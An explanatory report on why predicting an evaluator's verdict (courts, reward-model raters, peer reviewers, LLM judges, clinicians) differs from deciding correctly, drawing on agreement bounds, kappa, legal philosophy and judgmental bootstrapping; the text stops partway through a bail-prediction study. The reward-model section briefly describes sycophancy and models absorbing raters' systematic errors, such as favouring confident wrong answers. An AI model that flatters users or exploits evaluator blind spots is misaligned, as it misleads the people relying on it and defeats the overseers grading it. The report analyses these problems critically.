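# Predicting an Evaluator's Verdict and Deciding Correctly: Courts, Reward Models, Peer Review and AI Graders

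## What is the difference between predicting a verdict and deciding correctly?

Developers train many AI systems on the decisions of human evaluators and test many others against them. These decisions include court rulings, raters' choices between two chatbot answers, peer reviewers' recommendations and teachers' marks. A system can become very good at predicting such decisions without becoming good at deciding correctly, because evaluators make mistakes and an accurate prediction includes those mistakes.

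Suppose a physics teacher marks exam answers right or wrong but never notices wrong units, which the exam's rules count as wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong only because of their units. The teacher passes those 100 and marks the other 900 correctly. The school then trains a program on these marks. If the training works perfectly, the program gives the same marks as the teacher, so it also passes answers whose only fault is a wrong unit. A second program that marked every answer correctly would match the teacher on only 900. Ranking the two programs by how often they match the teacher would therefore put the less accurate one first.

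The *evaluator* is the person or body whose decisions a system learns from or has to match, such as the teacher in this example, a judge, a rater or a panel of reviewers. The *verdict* is what the evaluator decides in a given case. The *correct answer* is what the evaluator was supposed to find, and *ground truth* is a record of the correct answer obtained independently of the verdict, for instance by checking every unit against an answer key. *Agreement* is how often a system's output matches the verdict. *Accuracy* is how often an output or a verdict matches the correct answer. The teacher's accuracy is 90%. The program that copies the teacher has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy, while its rival has 90% agreement and 100% accuracy.

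The teacher's blind spot is a *systematic error* because it recurs in the same kind of case. Averaging the marks of ten teachers who share it would not reduce it. *Noise* is error that varies from one occasion or evaluator to the next, so it tends to cancel in an average. Peer review has a lot of noise. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an example from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which had two committees judge the same papers. Roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

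Noise and systematic error affect a forecaster differently. A forecaster can't tell from a paper which committee will review it, so noise limits how often its predictions can match the verdicts (to around 80% for the task that Konan and colleagues set their models, on an estimate they call loose). Systematic error is predictable, so a program can learn it like any other regularity in the data and match the verdicts more often as a result.

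### Four kinds of system

**Legal outcome prediction** is forecasting by computer how a court will rule. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes the task as predicting the court's final order from the facts and claims, and calls that order the ground truth. This report calls it a verdict. The correct answer is the order that the law requires on the facts, which a court can get wrong, though in some settings the verdict arguably determines what is correct. When *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of its forecasts for US civil cases were correct, "correct" means that the case ended in the forecast win, loss or settlement.

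A **reward model** is a model that developers fit to predict which of two AI answers human raters will pick as better. They then use its score to train a chatbot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such a model approximates human preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved. The correct answer is the one that is actually true, or more useful to the person asking, and raters can easily pick a different one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A related hazard is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

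An **automated peer reviewer** reads a research paper and returns scores or a recommendation to accept or reject it. Konan and colleagues trained theirs only on conferences' final decisions. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) instead gave existing language models the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS and compared the output with past decisions at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. They too call those decisions ground truth. But the correct answer depends on whether the paper's claims hold and whether the work deserves publication.

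An **LLM judge** is a large language model used to grade or compare outputs. The name goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. An LLM judge need not have learned from any particular evaluator, but developers usually check it against human raters, and *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) treats agreement with them as a central requirement. What counts as correct depends on the task. A solution to an equation is right or wrong regardless of what raters think, but there may be little basis for judging a poem other than readers' preferences.

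### How far agreement constrains accuracy

Suppose every case has a yes-or-no answer, the evaluator is right with frequency *e*, and the system agrees with the evaluator with frequency *a*. The system is right when it agrees with a correct verdict or disagrees with a wrong one. Since only two answers exist, whenever the system and the evaluator disagree, exactly one of them is right.

That makes the arithmetic short. Start from the evaluator's own accuracy, *e*. Every time the system departs from a wrong verdict it gains a case on the evaluator, and every time it departs from a right one it loses a case. Departures make up 1 − *a* of all cases. At worst they all fall on right verdicts, which leaves the system with *e* − (1 − *a*), or *a* + *e* − 1. (There must be enough right verdicts for this, which is the condition that *a* and *e* add up to at least 1.)

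At best the departures fall on wrong verdicts as far as these go round. If the system departs less often than the evaluator errs, some errors survive, a share of *a* − *e*. If it departs more often than the evaluator errs, the surplus departures must hit verdicts that were right, a share of *e* − *a*. Either way the system falls short of perfection by the gap between the two numbers:

*a* + *e* − 1 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *e*|

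Suppose an evaluator is right in 80 of 100 cases and a system agrees with the evaluator in 80. If the system disagrees in the 20 cases the evaluator gets wrong, it is right in all 100. If it instead disagrees in 20 cases the evaluator gets right, it repeats the evaluator's 20 errors, adds 20 of its own and is right in 60. The agreement score is 80% either way, and a system that is always right could not score higher with this evaluator.

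| Agreement with an evaluator who is right 80% of the time | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Rising agreement with an evaluator rules out the worst systems, but once agreement passes the evaluator's own accuracy, it also rules out the best ones, because some of the matches must be shared errors. For example, *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a program that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. Its test labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a system that scored much higher than that would be repeating some of the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, well below that level. The 97.1% is itself an estimate from 197 clips that one listener checked, and three of that listener's own labels turned out to be wrong on a second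 hearing.

Medical testing has dealt with the same problem for longer. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), advice from the US regulator to makers of such tests, works through an invented example of 220 patients. An established but imperfect test corresponds to the evaluator, a new test corresponds to the system, and a reference standard, the best available method of finding out who has the condition, supplies the ground truth. The two tests agree on 211 patients. Without the reference standard, an investigator would know this but not how often either test is right. The reference standard shows that both tests are wrong about 7 of those 211 patients and that the established test is right about 205 of the 220. By the formula, the new test must be right about between 196 and 214 patients. It is actually right about 212, made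 up of the 204 patients both tests get right and 8 of the 9 on which they disagree.

Looking up the correct answer only where the two tests disagree saves work, but it doesn't reveal how accurate either test is because it misses the errors they share. In this example, it would show that the new test was right in 8 of the 9 disagreements but would miss the 7 shared errors. The FDA also warns against using such a check to revise the original results. Doing so here would raise apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise it.

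Without ground truth, we can draw conclusions about accuracy only by making assumptions about where the errors fall. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that a system's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the evaluator if, in the cases the evaluator gets wrong, the system is more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat the evaluator's wrong one. That assumption would narrow the range in the 80% example from 60–100% to 80–100%. They also bound the evaluators' own accuracy. If one evaluator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average accuracy in a large pool is at most the square root of the average agreement between its members, so evaluators who agree 81% of the time are right at most about 90% of the time.

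The condition on the system is the main concern. A program that has learned the evaluator's systematic errors violates it, and training on the evaluator's verdicts exposes a program to those errors. The physics program, for example, repeats every error the teacher makes.

Someone who has measured how often an evaluator passes wrong answers and fails right ones can instead correct the pass rate for those errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for a human checker who passes or fails a model's answers. If the checker passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time will have a pass rate of 72%, which is the 60% that were right plus 30% of the other 40%. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.72 and dividing by 0.7 recovers the 60%, which checking more answers would not do. The correction assumes that the 30% stays constant. If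 a model's mistakes are mostly of the sort the checker overlooks, more than 30% of its wrong answers will pass.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Most of the evidence on these systems is reported as one of two numbers. The first, percentage agreement, is the share of cases in which two parties give the same answer. It is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high, because two parties who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Yamada and colleagues tested their automated reviewer on papers from 2017–2024, and rejecting every paper would have matched 65% of the conference's decisions.

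Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect if each party kept its own overall rate of yes and no but handed out its answers independently of the other's. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The numerator is how far the two parties' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. The rule that rejects every paper has a kappa of 0. In the FDA's example, the new test is positive for 45 patients and the established test for 44, so they would agree 67.7% of the time by chance. They actually agree 95.9% of the time, so kappa is 0.87.

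Under Landis and Koch's convention, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher ones as "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify a kind of shoulder injury, uses these labels but describes them as arbitrary. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, reports that its LLM judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, while the humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Percentage agreement can be high while kappa is low if nearly all the cases fall on one side. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found this in one category when comparing three language models' annotations of the same material.

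Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. The FDA reworks its example with four times as many healthy patients, without changing how either test behaves. Percentage agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, while kappa, calculated from the same table, falls from 0.87 to 0.81. A kappa from one set of cases is therefore a poor guide to another set in which the trait being judged is rarer or more common.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared error. Patients whom both tests misdiagnose count as agreement, just like those both diagnose correctly. The program that passes every answer with a wrong unit, as the physics teacher does, has a kappa of 1.

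## When does the evaluator's verdict settle what is correct?

The formula relating agreement to accuracy assumes that every case has a correct answer and that the evaluator can miss it. A physics exam fits this assumption because a wrong unit is an error under its rules, even if the teacher marks it correct. It is less clear that a supreme court can miss the correct answer, since no other court can overturn its rulings. It is also less clear that a reader can be wrong about which of two poems is more enjoyable. If the verdict determines which answer is correct, agreement and accuracy are equal, so a program that predicts every verdict also gets every case right.

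### Law as a prophecy of what courts will do

The classic statement of this view for law is Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, argued that people pay lawyers to tell them when courts are likely to take away their money or freedom. A "bad man" who cares nothing for morality, principles or axioms has as much reason to want that prediction as anyone else. Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that a court will make you pay damages if you break it.

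Holmes also doubted that logic could settle the hard cases. He complained that people talk about dissenting judges as if one side had got its sums wrong. In his view, a ruling rests on an often unconscious judgment about competing social aims, which may be impossible to settle for good. If he was right, some cases have no correct answer independent of the court's decision.

The definition works well for a lawyer advising a client, but it fails when the person asking is the judge. If a judge deciding whether a contract is binding takes "What is the law?" to mean "What will this court decide?", she is asking for a forecast of her own ruling, and either answer will come true if she adopts it. A trial judge could try to forecast the court of appeal's ruling instead, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court whose ruling they could forecast.

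In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart accepted that predictions matter to private people and their advisers but denied that a court's own statements of the law could be predictions. He added that courts could not exist without rules, because only a rule giving certain people the authority to decide distinguishes a court's ruling from a private person's opinion.

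### A scorer can be final and still be wrong

Hart used a game to address the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Players often keep score without an official. Each applies the scoring rule as well as he can, and they mostly agree. A player who says that a run has been scored is applying the rule, not predicting what anyone else will say.

Now suppose the players appoint a scorer and make the scorer's rulings final. Disputes end sooner, and the score is what the scorer says it is, in the sense that a player's own view no longer affects the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. A scorer who is drunk, dishonest or mistaken may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts even though the ruling is wrong. An appeal doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to make the final decision, and that person can also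 make mistakes.

Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce. A player who calls out a score can only be predicting the announcement, and the scorer can't get the score wrong. A program trained on past announcements might match the scorer equally often in either game, but its rate of agreement would be the same thing as its accuracy only in scorer's discretion.

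Hart compared a court to the scorer in an ordinary game of cricket, who is supposed to apply the scoring rule. Judges inherit rules that they regard as binding, such as the rule that Acts of Parliament are law, and others can criticise a ruling for breaking those rules even when nobody can reverse it. Players can tolerate occasional bad rulings, but if the scorer ignored the rule often enough and the players accepted his rulings, they would no longer be playing cricket. Judges could transform a legal system in the same way, but Hart argued that this possibility doesn't show that it has already happened. He also thought that forecasts of courts' decisions usually succeed because judges follow rules, much as we can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally.

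Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court had made a similar observation in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about federal review of state convictions. He wrote that if there were a court above the Supreme Court, it would reverse many of the Supreme Court's reversals of state courts, and concluded that "we are infallible only because we are final". Jackson used "infallible" ironically to mean that nobody could correct the justices, which is what Hart called finality.

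Hart conceded part of Holmes's case. A rule such as "no vehicles in the park" clearly excludes a car, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car, because the rule's makers never weighed the children's fun against a quiet park. Whoever decides has to make a choice, and a reasonable choice need not be the only correct one. Unlike a scorer, a court whose rulings bind later courts also makes its choice law for the next case.

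Court records therefore mix cases that clear rules govern with cases that the rules leave open. Suppose that 70 of a court's 100 cases are governed by clear rules, and that the court decides 63 of those correctly. A program that predicts all 100 rulings as the court made them has reproduced 63 correct rulings, 7 mistakes and 30 choices. Its agreement with the court is 100% and its accuracy on the 70 governed cases is 90%, but accuracy is undefined for the other 30 because the rules don't determine a correct ruling.

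### Sorting the four kinds of system

The political philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under *perfect procedural justice*, we have an independent standard for a just result and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If equal slices are fair, for example, we can let whoever cuts the cake take the last slice. Under *imperfect procedural justice*, we have an independent standard but no procedure that is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, which should convict all and only the guilty but sometimes reaches the wrong verdict. Under *pure procedural justice*, there is no independent standard, and a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it, as with the winnings from a series of fair bets.

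Rawls added that a pure procedure has to be carried out. We can't call a distribution of money fair just because fair bets might have produced it. So even where the verdict settles the matter, a prediction can't replace the verdict. An opinion poll doesn't elect anyone, even if it correctly names the winner of every seat.

For courts, raters, peer reviewers and LLM judges, we can ask what would show that a verdict was wrong. Sometimes nothing would, as with a matter of taste, and sometimes a fact would. In other cases, the best available answer is that the evaluator would have decided differently after learning more or thinking longer. All three kinds of question arise in all four areas.

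| | The verdict settles it | A fact settles it | A better-informed evaluator would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | A choice that the rules leave open | Whether the defendant signed the contract | Whether a driver took reasonable care |
| Raters' preferences | Which joke the rater finds funnier | Whether a stated drug dose is right | Which advice would serve the person better |
| Peer review | Whether the conference accepts the paper | Whether a proof is valid | Whether the work is important enough to publish |
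| Grading by LLM judges | Which poem a reader enjoys more | Whether an equation's solution is right | How good an essay's argument is |

The verdicts in the first column settle less than they may seem to. A conference's decision settles whether a paper is accepted, as the scorer's ruling settles whether a run counts, but not whether the paper deserved acceptance. Raters are authorities on what they find funny, but the people who will use the chatbot may have a different sense of humour, so a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly can still be wrong about what those users find funny.

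### What a better-informed evaluator would say

A rater may have to choose between two summaries of a 300-page report without having read the report. There is no answer key, but the rater can clearly choose badly. We call a summary better, roughly, if the rater would choose it after reading the report carefully, with enough time and without being swayed by a confident tone. The correct answer is then the verdict of an idealised version of the evaluator.

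David Hume proposed a standard of this kind for art in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), where he appealed to the joint verdict of practised, discerning and unprejudiced critics. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

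We can seldom check a rater's or reviewer's verdict against a direct measurement. Nobody observes the idealised verdict, so nobody can count how often real verdicts match it. A developer can give raters more time, hire experts or convene a panel, but this only produces another real verdict, which can also be wrong. If a longer review changes 15 verdicts out of 100, we have learned that those 15 were unstable. To call the changes corrections, we have to assume that the longer review was better. That is plausible for the summaries, but less so if the panel shares the raters' tendency to favour confident prose.

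It is also unclear which features of the evaluator to idealise. Two referees given the same facts and unlimited time might still disagree about whether a paper is important, because they may value different things. Someone would then have to choose between two idealised verdicts.

American courts already face this difficulty. Judges who interpret statutes by their "ordinary meaning" ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words, and some now want to ask language models that question. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested doing so in a 2024 case about whether the term "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, ask what ground truth could show that a model had answered correctly. The reasonable reader is hypothetical, as prominent defenders of ordinary-meaning interpretation acknowledge.

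Advocates have used surveys as a substitute. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried different prompts on GPT until its answers resembled the results of a survey on what people count as a vehicle. Pruss and Allen object that this only reconstructs a result the researchers had already chosen as correct. The survey recorded what real people said, whereas "reasonable" is partly a value judgment about which readings deserve to count. The survey still has value, since real usage is evidence of how a reasonable person would read a word. But a close match shows only that GPT agrees with the respondents, and it takes a further argument to conclude that GPT reads the word as a reasonable person would.

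Claims to predict an idealised evaluator also appear in the business literature. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) quotes an article claiming that AI can learn from people's past behaviour what they would decide "absent lapses in rationality". But past behaviour includes the lapses, and the record of verdicts doesn't identify the systematic ones as lapses.

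### Does a forecast give a judge a reason?

Suppose a program that was right in 85% of its test cases forecasts that the claimant will win. In *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, Prakken (2024) recalls that a Dutch judge predicted in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they departed from such forecasts. This requirement makes sense only if the forecast shows what a competent colleague would normally decide in this case, and Bex and Prakken argue that it doesn't.

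They argue first that the 85% carries over to new cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same and the program did well on the test for the right reasons. Even then, the figure describes a class of cases, while the judge has to decide a particular one. Prakken gives the example of Claudia, who is Italian. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week, we might put the chance that Claudia does at 98%, until we learn that she is allergic to it. Judges likewise always know more about a case than the class it belongs to, because they have read the file.

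The program may, for instance, be right in nearly all the easy cases and wrong in many of the hard ones. The judge has to study a case in the usual way to find out which kind it is, and Bex and Prakken say that by then she can ignore the program's forecast.

This is a convincing argument against treating the forecast as the default ruling, but it doesn't prove that the forecast is useless. Judges misread files, and one who disagrees with a usually reliable forecast might sensibly look again, as she might if a colleague disagreed. Bex and Prakken accept that judges have good reasons to look at what colleagues decide in similar cases, but they object that nobody has shown how to combine a bare forecast with the details of a case, and that judges may defer to the forecast too readily.

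Their other argument, which doesn't depend on probabilities, is that a judge has to justify a ruling with legal grounds, and "most of my colleagues would rule this way" is not a ground on which one party deserves to win. A court forecaster differs from a program that detects skin cancer better than doctors do, though some people compare the two. The cancer program and the doctor have the same task, and examining the cells under a microscope shows which of them was right. The forecaster's task is to predict the judge, so a correct prediction of a legally mistaken ruling still counts as a success.

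Bex and Prakken's second 2021 paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, lists uses of prediction that these objections don't rule out. Litigants can use forecasts to estimate their chances, as Holmes's bad man wanted to do. Researchers can use them to look for bias across many rulings, and courts can plan their work with programs that predict how long cases will last. A program that gives legal grounds for its forecast might also help a judge. She should assess those grounds as she would an article in a law journal, and disregard the program's success rate.

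They also concede that there would be no objection in principle to following the program if doing so led to fewer wrong rulings in the long run and the legal system aimed to minimise wrong rulings. But they think most legal procedures aim to do justice in each individual case, and they compare a system that minimises total errors to a bank that cares more about its total losses than about any one customer. These aims overlap, because each litigant also has an interest in a lower risk of a wrong ruling. The harder obstacle is practical, since showing that the program makes fewer mistakes requires ground truth, which a file of past verdicts doesn't contain.

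### Objections that a perfect forecast would not answer

Some objections to automating judges would remain even if forecasting improved. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, point out that judges in common-law countries such as England and the US make law as well as apply it, because their rulings bind later courts. A judge sometimes has to change the law as society's moral views change, but a model trained on past rulings bases its predictions on what courts have already decided.

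They also describe risks that would remain if programs matched human ability. England had 3,174 judicial posts in 2020, held by people who work separately and can check one another. Replacing many of them with one system would concentrate power and could spread a single fault through every court. It would also be harder to say who was responsible for a bad ruling. Unlike a judge, the system would not be subject to the law it made.

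The argument from lawmaking is weaker in countries such as France and Germany, where past rulings influence later courts but don't bind them, and for junior judges, who mostly apply what higher courts have decided. Some scholars have therefore proposed automating the lowest courts and leaving appeals to humans. Valvoda and colleagues would prefer that researchers build tools for lawyers. A lawyer's argument succeeds if it persuades the judge, so predicting the verdict is close to what a lawyer needs.

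Pruss and Allen object that the US Constitution gives judges the job of deciding cases, so a judge who let an opinion poll decide, or a model that predicted the poll, would be failing in that duty even if the result were fair. They compare it to flipping a coin, which would also remove the judge's personal bias. Newsom agrees that no judge should apply a model's answer mechanically, so the dispute is about how much weight judges can give the answer before they have in effect stopped deciding.

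In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Afrouzi imagines a creature that predicts every ruling word for word from patterns in earlier texts. It announces that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true explanation is that certain words tend to follow certain others, which gives him no reason to pay. The creature could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because we don't expect a market forecast to justify anything. But we expect a judge to rule based on reasons.

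The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that an AI judge need only write persuasive reasons, however it reached the result. Afrouzi replies that reasons added after a ruling are not its basis. The basis matters most when several outcomes would be defensible, since the chosen outcome is then right partly because a defensible process led to it. This is close to Rawls's point that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if it is actually carried out.

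Juries are a problem for this argument because they give no reasons, and Afrouzi admits that the argument may not extend to jury trials. It also depends on the premise that a system built on correlations can't decide for reasons. One objection is that human reasoning runs on brain cells, none of which understands law. Afrouzi answers that the reasoning takes place at a higher level than the cells. A defender of AI judges could say the same about a language model that works through the statute and both sides' arguments before ruling, provided that this work determines the ruling.

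### Consistency as a reason to follow the forecast

The strongest reply to these critics is that consistency between judges is itself a legal value. If one judge would send a defendant to prison for two years and another would give the same defendant five, the sentence depends on which judge hears the case. Valvoda and colleagues themselves count treating like cases alike among the basic principles of the rule of law, and they list greater consistency as a benefit of legal software. On this view, what other judges would decide is a legal reason for deciding the same way. That reason has most force where the rules leave a choice open, because no independently correct answer competes with it. Hart noted that it matters a great deal that everyone drives on the same side of the road, but not which side the law chooses.

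Bex and Prakken answer that consistency can mean two things. One is that different judges would decide the same case alike. A court system could achieve this at once by making every judge follow the same program, but the judges would then repeat any mistakes in the program's training data. The other is that similar cases end alike. A forecast may not help with this, since a program that works from wording can miss a small difference that matters legally. Language models may not even give steady answers. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Stein and colleagues (2026) call the experimental results offered in support of these models "brittle and frequently arbitrary".

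Consistency is a reason to follow a forecast mainly when any reasonable answer would do as long as everyone gives the same one. Even then, a published guideline could produce the same uniformity, and the parties could read it and argue against it. When most judges misapply a clear rule, a judge who follows the forecast repeats their error against another litigant.

If every judge followed the program's forecasts, its success would also mean something different. Bex and Prakken note that its measured accuracy would rise to 100%, and that people would tend to treat the predicted ruling as the legally correct one even when nothing justified it. In Hart's terms, the courts would have started to play "scorer's discretion", with the program as the scorer.

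## When does a model of the judge outperform the judge?

The program trained on the physics teacher's marks copied the teacher's failure to notice wrong units because that error is regular enough to learn. Suppose the teacher also gets tired and gives the wrong mark to a random 45 of the other 900 answers. Nothing in an answer predicts these mistakes. A program with enough past marks to learn from will give each answer the mark the teacher usually gives to similar answers, so it won't repeat them. The teacher then marks 855 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while the program marks about 900 correctly despite having learned only from the teacher's marks.

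The psychologist Robyn Dawes called this effect *judgmental bootstrapping* in 1971, a term unrelated to the bootstrap resampling method in statistics. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, had already worked out when it should happen and tested it on clinical psychologists.

### The lens model equation

Suppose a clinician reads a patient's scores on several psychological scales and rates how likely the patient is to be psychotic. The scores are her *cues*. To build a model of her, we use linear regression on her past ratings to find the weights on the cues that best reproduce those ratings. The model is the weighted sum of the cues. The regression uses no information about which patients were in fact psychotic.

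Goldberg compared clinicians with their models by *validity*, the correlation between ratings and the correct answers. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. His analysis uses an equation from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which people perceive the world through imperfect cues.

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 clinicians |
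|---|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Validity of the clinician's ratings | .28 | .35 |
| *r*ₘ | Validity of the model of the clinician | .31 | .33 |
| *R*ₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the correct answers | .46 | .46 |
| *R*ₛ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the clinician's ratings | .77 | .89 |
| *G* | Correlation between those two weighted sums | .68 | .72 |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained | .08 | .13 |

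To derive the equation, put the ratings and the correct answers on scales where each has a variance of 1. Then split each into the part that a weighted sum of the cues predicts and a remainder. The predicted parts have standard deviations of *R*ₛ and *R*ₑ, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*ₛ²) and √(1 − *R*ₑ²). Regression guarantees that a remainder doesn't correlate with any weighted sum of the same cues. The ratings can therefore track the correct answers only through the two predicted parts or through the two remainders, and validity is the sum of these contributions:

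*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The model of the clinician outputs only the predicted part of her ratings. It has no remainder, so the second term disappears, and a weighted sum of the cues predicts it perfectly, so *R*ₛ becomes 1. That leaves

*r*ₘ = *G* *R*ₑ

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the model beats the clinician when

*G* *R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

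The left side is the clinician's loss from applying her own weights inconsistently. The right side is her gain from anything useful the weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of two scores. If her departures from her usual weights are pure noise, *C* is 0 and the model outperforms her as long as her weights have any validity. If she departs from them for good reasons, *C* is positive and she may outperform the model.

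*G* appears in both validities because the model keeps the clinician's weights, including any wrong ones. A linear model does drop systematic errors that no weighted sum of the cues can represent, but a more flexible model could learn those too.

### 29 clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg reanalysed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear recorded diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which served as the ground truth. The clinicians saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. Meehl chose the task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scales, which a simple weighted sum of the scores should handle badly.

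The models still slightly outperformed the clinicians, with a typical validity of .31 compared with .28. With the table's values, the left side of the condition is about .07 and the right side is about .05. The clinicians used some valid information that their models did not capture, but their inconsistency lowered their validity more than that information raised it.

Of the 29 models, 25 were more valid than the clinician they came from, and no clinician beat her model by a sizeable margin. The models' advantage usually held on patients they had not been fitted to. When Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was more valid than the clinician in 79% of the comparisons. With a tenth of the cases, about 86 patients, the figure was 72%.

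Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modelling a typical one. The average had a validity of .35, slightly higher than the .33 of a model fitted to it. Averaging cancels much of the clinicians' noise, which raises *R*ₛ from .77 to .89 and leaves less for a model to remove. It also keeps the useful judgments that clinicians share, so the part of the ratings that the weighted sum misses is more informative, and *C* rises from .08 to .13. The left side of the condition falls to about .04 while the right side stays at about .05, so a model of the average loses more validity than it gains.

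Modelling and averaging thus both remove the same noise. Averaging worked better here, but it requires every clinician to rate every patient. A model requires the clinicians' ratings only once, and Goldberg suggested modelling the average where their time is scarce, since that model's .33 is still higher than the typical clinician's .28.

Both methods were far less accurate than a regression fitted to the actual diagnoses, which reached .46. A simple formula that adds three of the scales and subtracts two others reached .44. Modelling the typical clinician closed only about a sixth of the gap between .28 and .46. Most of the remaining gap was due to the clinicians' weights, which the models copied.

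### How general is the effect?

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Mean validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for the models of them. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable, when the judges were less consistent and when they had less expertise. It was smaller when judges had to work out the cue values themselves, perhaps because they noticed things the researchers hadn't recorded.

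The average gain of .09 probably overstates the models' advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' validity from *G* and *R*ₑ rather than by testing them on new cases, which they acknowledge is the only real test. Many of the laboratory papers also didn't report *C*, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to 0. That was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data, but a model can hardly do worse than the judge when *C* is 0.

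*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) stayed closer to real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. Colin Camerer's 1981 review had concluded that linear models of judges work well across different types of task, but Kaufmann and Wittmann objected that it included laboratory tasks. Their own analysis also favoured the models overall, especially when the ground truth was an objective outcome such as a bankruptcy. Unlike Karelaia and Hogarth, they found no clear evidence that the judge's expertise mattered.

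The individual results vary a lot. Kaufmann and Wittmann list 39 comparisons from medicine, business, education and psychology. The model had the higher validity in 28, the judge in 10, and one was a tie. The median gain was .04, close to Goldberg's .03. Clinicians who estimated people's IQ from the Rorschach ink-blot test beat their models by .14 to .17, whereas students who forecast other students' grades lost to theirs by .17 in one study. A model of a judge is usually a little better than the judge, but relying on this in a particular case is risky without some ground truth to check it against.

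### Predicting bail judges

A much larger test comes from New York City's bail courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The ground truth is therefore whether the defendant appears, which court records eventually show for everyone who was released.

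Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, built two models from records of 554,689 cases. Both used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. One was trained on released defendants' later behaviour to predict who would fail to appear. The other, which they call the "predicted judge", was trained only to predict whether judges would release someone, with no data on what defendants did afterwards. The predicted judge is a modern version of Goldberg's model of the clinician, using decision trees instead of a weighted sum.

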